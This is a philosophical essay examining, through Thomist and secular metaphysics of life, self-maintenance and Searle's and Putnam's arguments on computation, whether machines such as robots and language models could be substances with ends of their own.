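Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that philosophers ask whether anything a computer does could count as thought but rarely ask what the thinker would be. His reasoning applies equally to ends. If a system has a goal of its own, there must be something whose goal it is. He considers several candidates for the thinker, three of which correspond to things people might mean by "the model".

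One candidate for the thinker is the hardware. Olson thinks this is the best answer, because thinking would then be an activity of a material thing. He also shows that it conflicts with what many people believe about artificial minds. If the thinker is a piece of hardware, switching off the program does not destroy the thinker, and copying the data to another machine does not move it. This answer is particularly awkward for a language model, because operators usually spread a large model over many chips, and the same chips work on many people's conversations at once. Operators can also continue a conversation on different chips from one reply to the next.

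Another candidate is the set of stored weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. These are like what Olson calls a program type, a sequence of instructions that many machines can run. He thinks the idea that a program type thinks is impossible to take seriously. It would exist even if no machine ever ran it, and it does not change when a machine does. If two computers ran the same program and only one was happy, the program would be both happy and not happy. The same goes for ends. If one copy of a model is trying to book a flight and another is trying to cancel it, the weights they share can't have both goals as their own.

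The remaining candidate is the single running copy of the program, which exists only while chips are carrying out its calculations. Olson treats a running program as a bundle of events, which has no mass and is not a material thing. He compares the claim that it thinks to the claim that a dance dances. Some philosophers reply that everything, including a stone, is a process. Thomists cannot give this reply, since they hold that a process happens in or to a substance.

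Even if one settles on hardware, Olson asks which parts of it make up the thinker. Nobody supposes that the keyboard is included. If the thinker includes only what is directly involved in thinking, it is a thin, spidery object of metal and silicon weighing an ounce or two. By the same rule, a human thinker would be made of nerve cells and have no hands. Worse, seeing and remembering names use different parts of the brain, so whatever sees a face would be a different thing from whatever remembers whose it is. Organisms avoid the problem because their boundaries depend on what takes part in their lives rather than in their thinking.

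Marmodoro and Page say that we can count dogs by the kind "dog", but we can't count blacks by the color black alone. There is one black if we count the dog and a great many if we count its hairs. On their reading of Aquinas, artifacts also borrow their principle of counting from something else. Language models seem to do the same, since there is one model if we count sets of weights, perhaps many thousands if we count running copies, and some other number if we count clusters of chips. A Thomist can fairly take this as a sign that none of them is a substance, but it isn't proof, because some living things are hard to count too. A grove of aspens, for example, may be a single root system with thousands of trunks.

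### Abilities nobody wrote

Language models can do things that no programmer wrote instructions for. Engineers train a network to predict the next word, and it can then translate, summarize and write computer programs. By Stump's definition, training might seem to have produced new powers and perhaps a new form.

Feser says that machine learning makes no difference, because the architectures of learning systems, like those of earlier computers, are designed to simulate intelligence. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, who may invent ever more convincing tricks but will never perform real magic, because they use only ordinary means. This leaves out the fact that engineers designed the training procedure but not each ability that came out of it. His stronger point, taken from Searle, is about symbols and their meanings, and it applies whatever the system has learned.

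One can reach a similar result without mentioning intelligence. Training changes numbers, which a machine stores as electric charges in memory. The chips remain the same kind of chips. They carry out the same multiplications and additions with trained weights as with random ones, and anyone with the weights and enough time could work out any given response by hand. The result of training is a new and extremely complicated arrangement, whose effects are emergent only in Bedau's weak sense.

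A thing's origin does not settle what form it has, so it does not matter here that nobody wrote the neural network's ability. In Feser's example, a pile of stones at the foot of a hill has an accidental form although nobody arranged it. If human authorship is irrelevant to the form of bread, it would be inconsistent to treat its absence as decisive for a neural network.

A defender of AI might answer that a child's learning also consists in changes to connections, in this case between nerve cells, and that nobody writes the child's abilities either. The Thomist can agree. A child who learns French is already a substance and acquires a new quality, which is an accidental change. On this view, learning can add any number of abilities to a substance but doesn't create one. The reply is consistent, but it means the Thomist has to show that the untrained machine is not a substance. Nothing the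 trained machine does could then change the verdict, which critics will probably regard as a weakness.

### Other views of artifacts

Even Aristotelians disagree about the low status of artifacts. Corkum (2023), in *Aristotle on Artifactual Substances*, argues, against the standard reading, that Aristotle counted artifacts as substances. In his view, they are less fundamental than natural substances because they partly depend on them, but they can still support qualities of their own. Marmodoro and Page also think that Aristotle counted artifacts as substances, because an artifact's function gives it a kind of unity, and that Aquinas departed from him here.

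Lynne Rudder Baker, an American philosopher who worked outside the Thomist tradition, held that artifacts are as real as anything else. She thought that when a sculptor shapes a lump of clay, a statue comes into existence. The lump constitutes the statue but is not identical to it, since squashing the statue would destroy it and leave the lump. In the same way, a computer might constitute a thinker that exists only while the right program is running. Olson objects that the computer and the thinker would then be physically identical, with the same surroundings and history, yet only one would be conscious. Baker's view contradicts the claim that a machine is merely an arrangement of more basic things. It is less of a problem for the claim that machines have no natural ends, because she held that an artifact's purpose depends on its makers' intentions.

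Peter van Inwagen argues that particles compose a larger object only when their activity constitutes a life, a process that takes in material, imposes a complex organization on it and later expels it. On this view there are organisms but, strictly speaking, no computers, only particles arranged in the way we call a computer. Olson uses the same account of life to fix the boundaries of organisms. In his chapter he concludes only that nobody has yet said which part of a computer could be a thinker, not that computers do not exist.

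Van Inwagen agrees with the Thomists that a machine is an arrangement of things rather than one thing, but he reaches this conclusion without appealing to substantial forms or testing for irreducible powers. His principle also implies that there are no composite things such as water molecules, lumps of copper or loaves of bread, which are among the standard Thomist examples of non-living substances.

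## Whether a machine ever acts on itself for its own sake

On Koons's account of form, the difference between a vine and a laptop depends on whether machines can maintain themselves. Premise 3, that life and thought are immanent and machine activity is not, raises a similar issue. Thomists base this premise on what Aquinas wrote about life, which he understood much more broadly than biologists do.

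### What Aquinas meant by life

Aquinas's main discussion is in the *Summa Theologiae*, in the question translated on New Advent as *Question 18. The life of God*. He begins with animals because they are obviously alive. People say that an animal starts to live when it starts to move itself, and that it has died once it moves only when something else moves it. He concludes that living things are those that move themselves, in a broad sense of "move" that includes growing, sensing and understanding. Aquinas says that a flowing stream gets its motion from whatever produced the stream. People called such water "living" because it seems to move itself, but he says its motion only resembles life.

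Living things control their own movements to different degrees. A plant carries out its growth, but its nature fixes both the form it acts through and the end it grows toward. An animal acquires the form it acts through from its senses, as when a dog sees a rabbit and chases it, but instinct still sets the end. Human beings can also set ends for themselves by reasoning, though Aquinas says they cannot doubt first principles or help willing their last end. A thing can therefore move itself toward a goal it did not choose, so engineers' choice of a machine's goal does not by itself show that the machine fails to move itself.

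Aquinas offers another way to exclude machines. He distinguishes a principal agent, which acts through its own form, from an instrument, which carries out an action by virtue of the principal agent's form. A Thomist can say a robot is an instrument of its makers. But this argument depends on premise 1, because a robot with a substantial form would have its own form to act through.

The contrast between immanent and transeunt action comes from a reply in the same discussion. Transeunt actions, such as heating and cutting, pass into external matter and perfect the thing heated or cut, meaning they complete it in some respect. Immanent actions, such as understanding, sensing and willing, remain in the agent and perfect the agent.

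In the *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas uses a related idea to explain how God the Father can have a Son. He says that the higher a thing's nature, the more inward is whatever comes from it. Fire belongs to the lowest rank because it can produce more fire only by changing another body. A plant forms its seed within itself. But in a later passage, which Briggs reproduces in *Summary Against Modern Thought*, Aquinas adds that the offspring ends up entirely outside the parent. Sensation begins with something outside the animal and ends in the animal's imagination and memory. The human intellect can know itself, though it too depends on the senses. Aquinas therefore treats inwardness as a matter of degree even among living things, and he thinks only God has it completely.

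### Feeding and thinking

Feeding and understanding are immanent in different ways. *Actio immanens* (2003) contrasts a bird building a nest, which is outside the bird, with a bird building its own cells from food and a person forming the concept of a plant. The cells and the concept both stay inside the one who produces them. But feeding changes the matter of the bird's body and involves one part of the body acting on another. Forming a concept, as Aquinas describes it, is not a change of that sort. Feeding and growth can therefore be called vital immanence, and sensing and understanding cognitive immanence.

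According to *Actio immanens*, the most common examples of immanent activity are intellectual. Aquinas's examples in the *Summa* (understanding, sensing and willing) are also all mental. De Poissy's Scholastic manual, *Christian Philosophy*, defines a living being as one capable of immanent action, a definition that includes plants at the lowest degree of life and God at the highest.

A computer does not feed or grow, but this does not show that it does not think. In Aquinas's view, God and the angels live and understand without metabolism. He explains that living things on earth need nourishment because they are perishable, and that imperishable natures do not need it. In *Question 18*, a commentary on this part of the *Summa*, Budziszewski (2024) says that textbook lists of functions such as nutrition and excretion define only biological life. He adds that it would be foolish to deny that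 God is alive because God does not excrete.

A Thomist can reply that computers are perishable, so the exception for angels does not cover them. Aquinas says that life on earth never occurs without a vegetative soul, the principle of feeding and growth, because perishable things need food to last. But technicians can keep a computer running for years by replacing its parts, and Aquinas's reason does not explain why thinking itself would require feeding. To rule out thought in machines, Thomists need an argument specifically about cognitive immanence.

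### Oderberg's definition applied to four machines

*Organic Powers* (Tugby, 2020) quotes a 2008 paper in which Oderberg defines immanent causation as causation that begins with the agent, ends in the agent and is for the agent's sake. Oderberg explains the last condition by saying that a living thing acts to produce, conserve and repair its proper functioning as the kind of thing it is.

He has also put the idea in terms meant for philosophers who dislike talk of final causes. In a passage from "The Great Unifier", quoted in *On Teleology and Self-Perfection* (2017), he says that organisms act for their own sustenance, maintenance and development, and that their parts serve the flourishing of the whole. An organism need not set itself this goal, and even human beings do not set all of it. Feser (2014) gives the example of digestion, which benefits the animal even though it also produces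 waste. By contrast, a rock that knocks into another does not benefit from the collision.

Copper's tendency to conduct does not satisfy the third clause because it does not serve the good of a whole. According to an article from the Thomistic Institute, the same is true of most natural directedness. The table applies the three clauses to four things that machines do.

| Activity | Begins in the agent? | Ends in the agent? | For the agent's sake? |
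|---|---|---|---|
| A robot returns to its charger | Yes, if the robot is one agent | Yes, on the same condition | Disputed |
| A program repairs its own code | Yes, if it runs the check unprompted | Only if the old and new versions are one agent | Depends on what makes code faulty |
| A language model writes a reply | Usually not, since a prompt starts it | Partly, since its output becomes its input | Depends on whether it understands |
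| A training step changes a model's weights | Not if the training program is separate from the model | Yes | Depends on whether better prediction is good for the model |

When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery runs low, an internal sensor registers the drop in voltage, the robot finds its dock by an infrared signal, and current flows into the battery. The process seems to begin and end in the robot. A Thomist may object that one part acts on another, the sensor on a processor, the processor on a motor and the motor on the wheels. Feser (2010), in *ID theory, Aquinas, and the origin of life*, says that in nonliving things, analysis always shows that the end result lies outside the cause.

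But digestion can be analyzed in the same way, as acid acting on food and the gut passing nutrients to the blood. Oderberg accepts that immanent processes can include such exchanges between organs. If these processes are still immanent, it must be because the organs belong to one agent. According to premise 1, the robot's parts do not belong to one agent, but then it is premise 1 that excludes the robot.

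If the robot is one agent, only the third clause can exclude it. Charging keeps the robot able to clean, which benefits the floor's owner, but that does not rule out a benefit to the robot. Farmers bred dairy cows for human use, but a cow's digestion still benefits the cow.

The difference is easier to see if the owner reprograms the robot to run its battery flat every day. The battery will wear out sooner and the owner will have to buy another, but nothing bad seems to have happened to the robot, except in the sense that rust is bad for a car. Most people would probably agree, but this is a judgment about a case and gives someone who disagrees no reason to change their mind.

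Software repairing itself is less like an organism healing than it sounds. A program might test itself every night, find a failing test, rewrite the faulty lines and restart. The running copy edits a stored file and then stops, and a new copy starts from the edited file. If the agent is the running copy, the result lies outside it, rather as a plant's offspring ends up outside the plant. The stored file did not make the change, because a file does not act until a machine runs it. The second clause holds only if some continuing agent, perhaps the computer, both makes the change and undergoes it.

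Damage to a living thing is also judged by a different kind of standard from a fault in a program. A torn leaf is damaged by the standard of a healthy vine, whereas a line of code is faulty only by the standard of its tests, which a programmer could rewrite so that the same line counted as correct. The difference would be less convincing if the program wrote its own tests, though a Thomist would then ask why passing them would be better for the program.

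A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The user's prompt usually starts the process, but for Aquinas this would not rule out immanent action, since sensation also starts with something outside the animal. The finished text goes to a reader, but each token also goes back into the model as input for the next, and many models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Part of the activity therefore stays within the system while the conversation lasts.

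The model's weights do not change during a conversation, and nothing remains when it ends unless an operator saves the text. This doesn't show that the activity can't perfect the model, because a person with severe amnesia can understand a joke and forget it a minute later, and the understanding is immanent while it lasts. By Aquinas's definition, the model's intermediate steps perfect it if they amount to understanding, but not if they only rearrange symbols. We can't determine which is true from Oderberg's three clauses.

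Training is closer to learning. In a typical training step, a training program gives the network some text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual one, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. The changes stay in the model and last, but the process starts with the training program and the people who run it. A pupil also needs a teacher, but the pupil does the understanding, whereas the network seems to undergo the change without making it. One could reply that the training program is part of the agent, but that would leave open whether predicting text better is good for the model or only for the people who set that goal.

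A system that decided when to retrain itself on data it had collected would meet the first two clauses about as well as many animals do. A Thomist would have to exclude it on the ground that its activity is not for its own sake.

### Tugby's critique

Matthew Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, is sympathetic to Oderberg's approach. He works on causal powers, such as the power of salt to dissolve in water, and wants to know whether there is a kind of power that all organisms have and nothing else does. Powers to act on oneself for one's own sake look promising. He thinks philosophers can accept such powers without accepting substantial forms, and points out that Oderberg's 2008 account of the difference between living and nonliving things does not presuppose substantial forms. Premise 3 could then be accepted without premise 1. But the definition would have to separate organisms from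 everything else without appealing to forms, and Tugby doubts that it can.

He begins with cases that satisfy only the first two clauses. David Armstrong, an Australian metaphysician, used "immanent" for any causation that remains within a single thing. One of his examples is a radioactive atom, which decays without an outside trigger. Another is an object's persistence, if each moment of its existence causes the next. These examples are controversial, and some philosophers think radioactive emissions have no cause.

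Tugby finds a coasting spaceship more convincing. The ship's inertia keeps it moving, and no other object transfers energy to it. Something is clearly happening, in accordance with well-known laws, and it begins and ends in the ship. Oderberg can accept this, because a spaceship does not coast for its own sake. But the examples show that the third clause has to separate organisms from many things besides machines.

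The water cycle is a more serious problem. Water evaporates, condenses into clouds, falls as rain and evaporates again, and each stage makes the next one possible. Oderberg himself says that the stages have functions, because they contribute to a stable, systematic process. Tugby replies that the cycle then seems to do much of what Oderberg says is distinctive of life. It keeps itself going, its stages contribute to the whole, and it even seems to repair itself, since it returns to its normal rhythm after a severe drought.

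Oderberg answers that the water cycle has functions but no intrinsic purpose, because nothing can be good for it. He says that bacteria seek to flourish as much as human beings do, but that rocks do not flourish and nothing is good for evaporation. Tugby asks what justifies this distinction. Oderberg can't explain purpose by consciousness or desire, because he thinks plants and bacteria have purposes. If having a purpose requires neither, it is not obvious why the water cycle cannot have one.

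Oderberg also argues that he can describe the functions of the water cycle without mentioning any purpose. Tugby points out that one could describe a plant's functions the same way, and Oderberg would not conclude that plants have no purposes. The argument is especially weak for an Aristotelian, since Aristotelians believe that we often describe efficient causes correctly while leaving out the final causes that underlie them.

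Tugby then presents Oderberg with a dilemma. If we can understand flourishing only by already knowing what an organism is, then it is true by definition that only organisms act for their own sake, and the account of organisms in terms of immanent powers is circular. If flourishing does not depend on the idea of an organism, we need to explain why it would be absurd to say that the water cycle is flourishing when all its stages are working well.

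The circularity matters more for machines than for the water cycle. A Thomist who denies that a robot charges itself for its own sake on the grounds that robots are not alive cannot then use the absence of immanent causation to show that robots are not alive.

### Flourishing as a kind of value

Tugby tries several ways of explaining flourishing without circularity, one of which appeals to what a thing ought to do. E. J. Lowe, a British metaphysician, held that laws of nature describe how normal members of a kind ought to behave, so a bee ought to fly even if it spends its life stuck in a hive. But on Lowe's theory salt also ought to dissolve in water, so this does not distinguish living things from nonliving ones. Explaining flourishing as usefulness has a similar problem, because processes can be useful in inorganic systems too.

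Tugby considers it most plausible that using certain powers has inherent value for organisms and for nothing else. This value would make moral demands on anyone who can think about morality. People normally feel that they ought not to stop a horse from eating grass, even though the horse has no idea that grass is good for it, and they feel nothing similar about rocks. Tugby says the value must be real and independent of human interests, since otherwise the difference between organisms and other things would depend on us. He also treats it as basic, meaning that no biological fact explains it.

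Sentience would be easier to appeal to, but not all organisms can suffer. A very basic kind of awareness might cover single cells, but Tugby thinks it would also cover machines that respond to changes in their surroundings. Inherent value avoids both problems, but only because Tugby does not explain it in terms of anything else.

Philosophers also disagree about how much value each organism's activities have. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan worried that ranking lives by value could be used to justify mistreating some animals and people. The environmental philosopher John Nolt thinks that claims of equality between such different organisms reflect a human standard of justice. Tugby suggests three responses: the values might be equal after all, they might be unequal without justifying mistreatment, or they might not be comparable. He does not choose between them, and presents the whole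 theory as something to investigate rather than as his own view.

The proposal gives the Thomist the expected verdict about a robot vacuum cleaner, since hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to leave one with a flat battery. But the reason for the verdict would now be moral, and no study of the robot's circuits could confirm it. If two people disagreed about whether a much more sophisticated machine had a good of its own, each could only accuse the other of lacking moral sensitivity. Inherent value may therefore be a reasonable account of what people believe about horses and rocks, but it does not help much with disputed cases.

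### A boundary that may not be sharp

Tugby ends by considering the possibility that no sharp boundary separates organisms from other self-maintaining systems. He borrows an idea from the philosopher John Heil, who says that red things do not all share exactly the same property. They have similar properties, and these similarities are real but fade gradually into differences. Organisms might likewise have similar powers of self-maintenance without all sharing a single power. There would still be organisms, and the word "organism" would still mark a real difference between a vine and a stone.

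Biology offers some support for this. Biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive, and some once counted ecosystems as organisms. *The Meaning of 'Life'* (2025) likewise doubts that any set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for life. On Tugby's view, sophisticated robots could have powers much like those of organisms without being similar enough to count as organisms.

A commenter on Feser (2016), *Oderberg on final causes*, quotes Oderberg as asking why we should not expect "a kind of gradation in nature", from thin functions in inorganic things to rich purposes in living ones. Feser, however, says that living and nonliving substances differ in kind, not merely in degree. If Feser is wrong, premise 3 becomes a claim about how little today's machines resemble organisms, and engineers could make it less true over time.

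Tugby's examples give little reason to think that robots have interests, though. If a robot acts for its own sake only in the sense that rain does, the Thomist must give up the definition, but could just as well conclude that stable, self-renewing activity is common and that having a good of one's own requires something else.

### Whether immanent causation needs a further explanation

A Thomist can also reject the demand for a definition. Feser recommends Oderberg's essay "Synthetic Life and the Bruteness of Immanent Causation" as a defense of the Scholastic account of life. A brute fact is one that has no deeper explanation. If immanent causation is brute, we can accept it even though we cannot define it without mentioning life or flourishing, just as we can keep the idea of time even though every definition of it seems to use words such as "before". Tugby notes that Oderberg might not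 mind the circularity. In the 2008 paper, Oderberg says that we should derive the differences between living and nonliving teleology from what we already understand about the living and the nonliving.

Feser's defense also relies on the claim that some processes in an organism are irreducible, meaning they can be understood only as ending within and benefiting the organism as a whole. He regards immanent causation as one kind of final causation, and he argues that a universe without any natural ends could never produce life, because a cause cannot give what it does not in some way have. The cause need not resemble its effect, since a match can start a fire without being on fire, but it must already have the power to produce that effect.

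This reply works well enough for vines and rocks, which nearly everyone classifies the same way, but it is much less useful for a machine that people disagree about how to classify. Someone who says that a self-repairing robot acts for its own sake could also call that fact brute. The Thomist would then need an independent reason to say that the robot's activity is reducible when the vine's is not.

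Bruteness is also compatible with people making a living thing. Feser thinks scientists could in theory create life in a laboratory from inorganic materials, but only if the materials already had the power to produce life and the scientists did something to them that could not have happened without intelligence. He considers this very unlikely, because nobody has found life arising spontaneously from nonliving matter. If it happened, he would class the result with water made in a laboratory rather than with a mousetrap or a watch, which have no natural tendency to come into existence.

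### Self-maintenance without Aquinas

Philosophers and biologists outside the Thomist tradition have drawn similar contrasts between organisms and machines. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared an organism with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it. A watch cannot replace a missing part or make another watch. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive.

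According to Epoché Magazine's *Kant on the problem of the organism*, Kant thought that efficient causes fail to explain organisms, which seems to leave only purposes to explain them. He held that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes in order to study them, but unlike Feser, he did not conclude that we know there are purposes in nature. His view gives the Thomist a similar contrast between organisms and machines, but not the metaphysics of natural ends.

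In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components needed to keep it going. A cell is the standard example. Its chemistry builds a membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules the chemistry needs. Tugby uses Nolt's looser version, on which any function that helps a thing survive is autopoietic. Charging might therefore count as autopoietic for the robot vacuum cleaner, since it helps the machine keep operating. But the machine does not make its own battery, wheels or sensors, so it is not autopoietic in Maturana and Varela's sense.

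According to a handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society, Varela at first denied that autopoiesis involved teleology, but later argued, in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, that teleology helps explain life. One can therefore accept that an organism produces itself without accepting that it does so for its own good. Oderberg's third clause requires that the organism act for its own good.

Mossio and Bich (2014) give a more recent account, based on the structures that guide processes in an organism, which they call constraints. Blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood without turning into blood. The vessels depend on the heart to pump the blood that nourishes them, and the heart depends on the vessels to supply it with blood. Mossio and Bich argue that only a system whose constraints maintain one another in this way determines itself. Other circular processes are just chains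 of transformations, in which the system as a whole does not help determine what happens.

This is a better reply to the water cycle example than Oderberg's remark that nothing is good for evaporation. Sunlight, gravity and the shape of the land largely direct water's changes from liquid to vapor and back, and the cycle makes neither sunlight nor gravity. The exclusion is not perfect, since rain carves valleys that channel later rain, but this falls far short of a network in which every important part depends on the others for its upkeep.

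The account also explains how an organism can be self-maintaining even though it depends on its surroundings. *Two directions for teleology* (Cooper 2017) describes how Mossio and Bich combine closure of organization with openness to energy and matter. A vine needs sunlight and minerals from outside, but it makes its own leaves and roots. On this view, a robot is not self-maintaining because it does not make or replace the parts that use its electricity. Its need for electricity no more rules out self-maintenance than a vine's need for light does. A language model likewise does not make the chips it runs on, and people replace the ones that fail.

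### Whether a future machine could maintain itself

Neither the definition of autopoiesis nor the idea of constraints that maintain one another requires carbon or cells. According to Tugby, Nolt sees no reason why machines could not be autopoietic. Christopher Langton, who helped found the study of artificial life, went further. In a passage quoted in Banham's *Transcendental Philosophy and Artificial Life*, he describes life as a property of the way matter is organized, not of the matter itself. If so, a machine with the right organization would be alive whatever it was made from.

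A colony of robots could, in principle, mine ore, refine silicon and manufacture replacements for all its own parts, including the tools that make the parts. Each important structure would depend on the others, and the colony would need only energy and raw materials from outside. Present machines are a long way from this, but the obstacle is one of engineering. The secular accounts give no reason to deny that such a colony would maintain itself, though they give a clear reason to deny that a laptop does.

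Daniel Nicholson, a philosopher of biology, says that a machine gets its goals from outside, through design, whereas an organism determines its own. This contrast might exclude the colony as well. Cooper reports a similar view, that efficient causes fully explain an artifact and that the intention behind it is in the designer's mind. But suppose the colony's designers died and it continued to rebuild itself for a thousand years. Their intentions would explain why it had begun, but would no longer explain why its parts were still there.

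Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms, already makes it harder to distinguish organisms from machines by whether they were designed. Basl observes in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology* that many environmental ethicists attribute interests of their own to organisms but not to artifacts, and that something that is both forces them to reconsider. Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, argues from a broadly Aristotelian position that synthetic organisms differ in kind from both natural organisms and machines. If a synthetic organism had a substantial form, Feser would presumably reject at least the claim that it differs in kind from natural organisms, since he holds that a thing's origin does not determine what it is.

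Agency is the capacity to act and not merely undergo things. Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, allows that life may not be absolutely necessary for agency, though all the agents we know of at present are living things. This is a reason to expect agency in organisms, but it supports only a cautious claim about machines, because until recently living things were the only candidates to examine.

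Thomists could say that the robot colony is still an arrangement, because the steel in its machines remains steel and keeps its own form. Premise 1 would then exclude the colony whether or not it maintained itself. Or they could accept that the colony had become a living substance by an unusual route, as Feser says of life made in a laboratory. Neither answer would settle whether the colony understood anything, since a vine maintains itself without thinking.

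## Searle's argument that computation depends on an observer

Premise 4, that computation is observer-relative, would apply to a machine whether or not it could maintain itself. A robot colony that rebuilt itself for a thousand years after its designers died would still contain working circuits. But nobody would be left to interpret them as running programs, so if Searle is right, any goal that existed only in the programs would have disappeared with the designers.

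### Computation and implementation

Mathematicians define computation without mentioning any physical thing. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions, and mathematicians can prove theorems about such machines without building one. A simpler example is the function AND, which takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when both are 1. OR gives 1 when at least one is 1.

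Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the mathematical theory of computation does not explain this relation, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed one of the earliest accounts, which requires only a mapping. Suppose a program goes from state P to state Q. A physical system implements the program if we can pair the system's states with the program's so that, whenever the system is in a state paired with P, it next enters one paired with Q.

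### Searle's steps

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, was writing about brains, not machines. Many cognitive scientists thought that the brain is a computer in the same plain sense in which the heart is a pump, and that experiments would reveal which programs it runs. Searle argued that no experiment could reveal this. In outline, his reasoning is:

1. Computation, by definition, is the manipulation of symbols such as 0s and 1s.
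2. Physics does not define what a symbol is, or when two things are the same symbol.
3. So a physical state is a symbol only if someone treats it as one.
4. So nothing computes by virtue of its physics alone.

The evidence for step 2 comes from how computer scientists describe their own machines. A laptop's circuits contain voltages, and engineers choose which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0. In principle they could build the same computer out of water pipes or trained pigeons, because a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Manufacturers can also make carburetors out of different metals, but they could not use pigeons, because a carburetor has to produce a particular physical effect.

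A computer might multiply six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. It adds by changing binary digits, and it changes those by flipping switches. Cognitive scientists often grant that the circuit does not literally multiply, but insist that it does handle 0s and 1s. Searle answers that the switches only change voltage, so the 0s and 1s depend on an interpreter as much as the multiplication does. The user interprets what an ordinary computer does, but a brain has no user. He therefore concludes that "the brain is a digital computer" lacks a clear sense, not that it is false. In The New York Review of Books, he allows that someone might yet give it a clear sense.

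Step 3 needs more support than step 2 provides. Physics doesn't define "predator" either, and predators have very different bodies, but an animal is a predator because of what it does, whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle supports step 3 by comparing computers with chairs. Explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair unless somebody uses it or regards it as one. He likewise grants that scientists might discover a pattern of brain events that exactly matches the steps of a text editor. The pattern would be real, but he would not call it computation until someone interpreted it that way. He also supports step 3 by claiming that everything computes on the standard definition.

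### The wall and the rock

Searle says the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor. A wall contains an enormous number of molecules, and some pattern in their movements will match the steps of WordStar. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. If so, calling the brain a computer does not distinguish it from a wall.

Putnam had argued for a similar conclusion in more detail in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. His theorem concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof. Take a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals,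 and call the rock's physical condition in each interval s1, s2 and so on up to s7. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because it is exposed to changing radiation and gravity. We can then define two broader states:

- a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
- b = s2 or s4 or s6

During the seven minutes, the rock goes through the sequence a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock has done what the automaton does. The method works for any automaton of this kind and any object that never repeats a state. Putnam inferred that having a mind cannot consist in implementing the right automaton, because a rock would then have a mind.

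The person who draws up the pairing may be doing all the computation. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, an online essay, makes this point with a list of whole numbers. We could pair step 1 of any computation with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on, but this would only list the steps. Likewise, to find a language model's answer to a question in the wall's molecules, someone would first have to work out the answer by other means and then choose molecules to match it.

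### What Chalmers adds to the mapping

Chalmers turns this suspicion into a stricter definition of implementation. A system implements an automaton only if, for every rule P → Q, if the system were in a physical state paired with P, that state would cause it to enter a state paired with Q. The requirement covers what would happen as well as what does happen, so it applies even to rules that a particular run never uses.

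Putnam's rock fails in both respects. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered some other condition, and the pairing gives no reason to expect that condition to count as b. If the automaton had further states C and D with a rule leading from one to the other, nothing in the rock's seven minutes would correspond to that rule. The wall fails in the same way. A word processor has to show one letter if the typist presses E and another for R. A pairing based on a single run doesn't show how the molecules would have moved if the typist had pressed a different key.

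But Chalmers shows that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet the stricter definition. The clock reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial positions provide spare states to pair with the rules that the run did not use. Any object with these two parts therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this result but says that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow one another without branching.

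Automata with inputs branch, since the next state depends on the input as well as the current state. They are harder to imitate, but a system with a memory that records every input can do it. Chalmers compares a machine that always prints zero with one that works out whether each number is prime and then prints zero anyway. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements the second by this definition, even though it never tests a number. The definition still ignores too much of a machine's internal workings.

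Chalmers's solution is to divide each state into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of separate values, like the contents of the squares on Turing's tape, and the rules specify how each value depends on the others. A physical system must have a distinct region for each value, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, even for combinations of values that never occur. A mere record could imitate such an automaton only if every region stored the history of every other region. With only three regions, the record would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. No wall could do this, but Chalmers admits that an impossibly large object could, and he thinks this shows that his definition needs a further condition.

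Some critics doubt that unused possibilities should matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's theorem, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a program. Relying on unused possibilities may be a serious problem for someone who thinks that running a program produces consciousness, because it seems odd for a present experience to depend on things that do not happen. It is much less of a problem for an account of computing, since a chess program differs from a recording of its game in being able to respond to other moves.

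Searle anticipated this kind of reply. He thought a better definition could probably exclude the wall by requiring causal relations between a program's states, but that this would not solve the deeper problem, which was that symbols depend on an observer. So his argument has to work for systems with the right causal structure, and an ordinary electronic circuit is a better test of it than a wall.

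### One device, two functions

Consider a device with two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading 5 volts as 1 | Reading 5 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
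| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| | | **Function** | **AND** | **OR** |

The device computes AND if we read 5 volts as 1, and OR if we read 5 volts as 0. It passes Chalmers's test on both readings because its wires are separate and each row of the table holds true regardless of the actual inputs. Swapping the labels changes neither fact.

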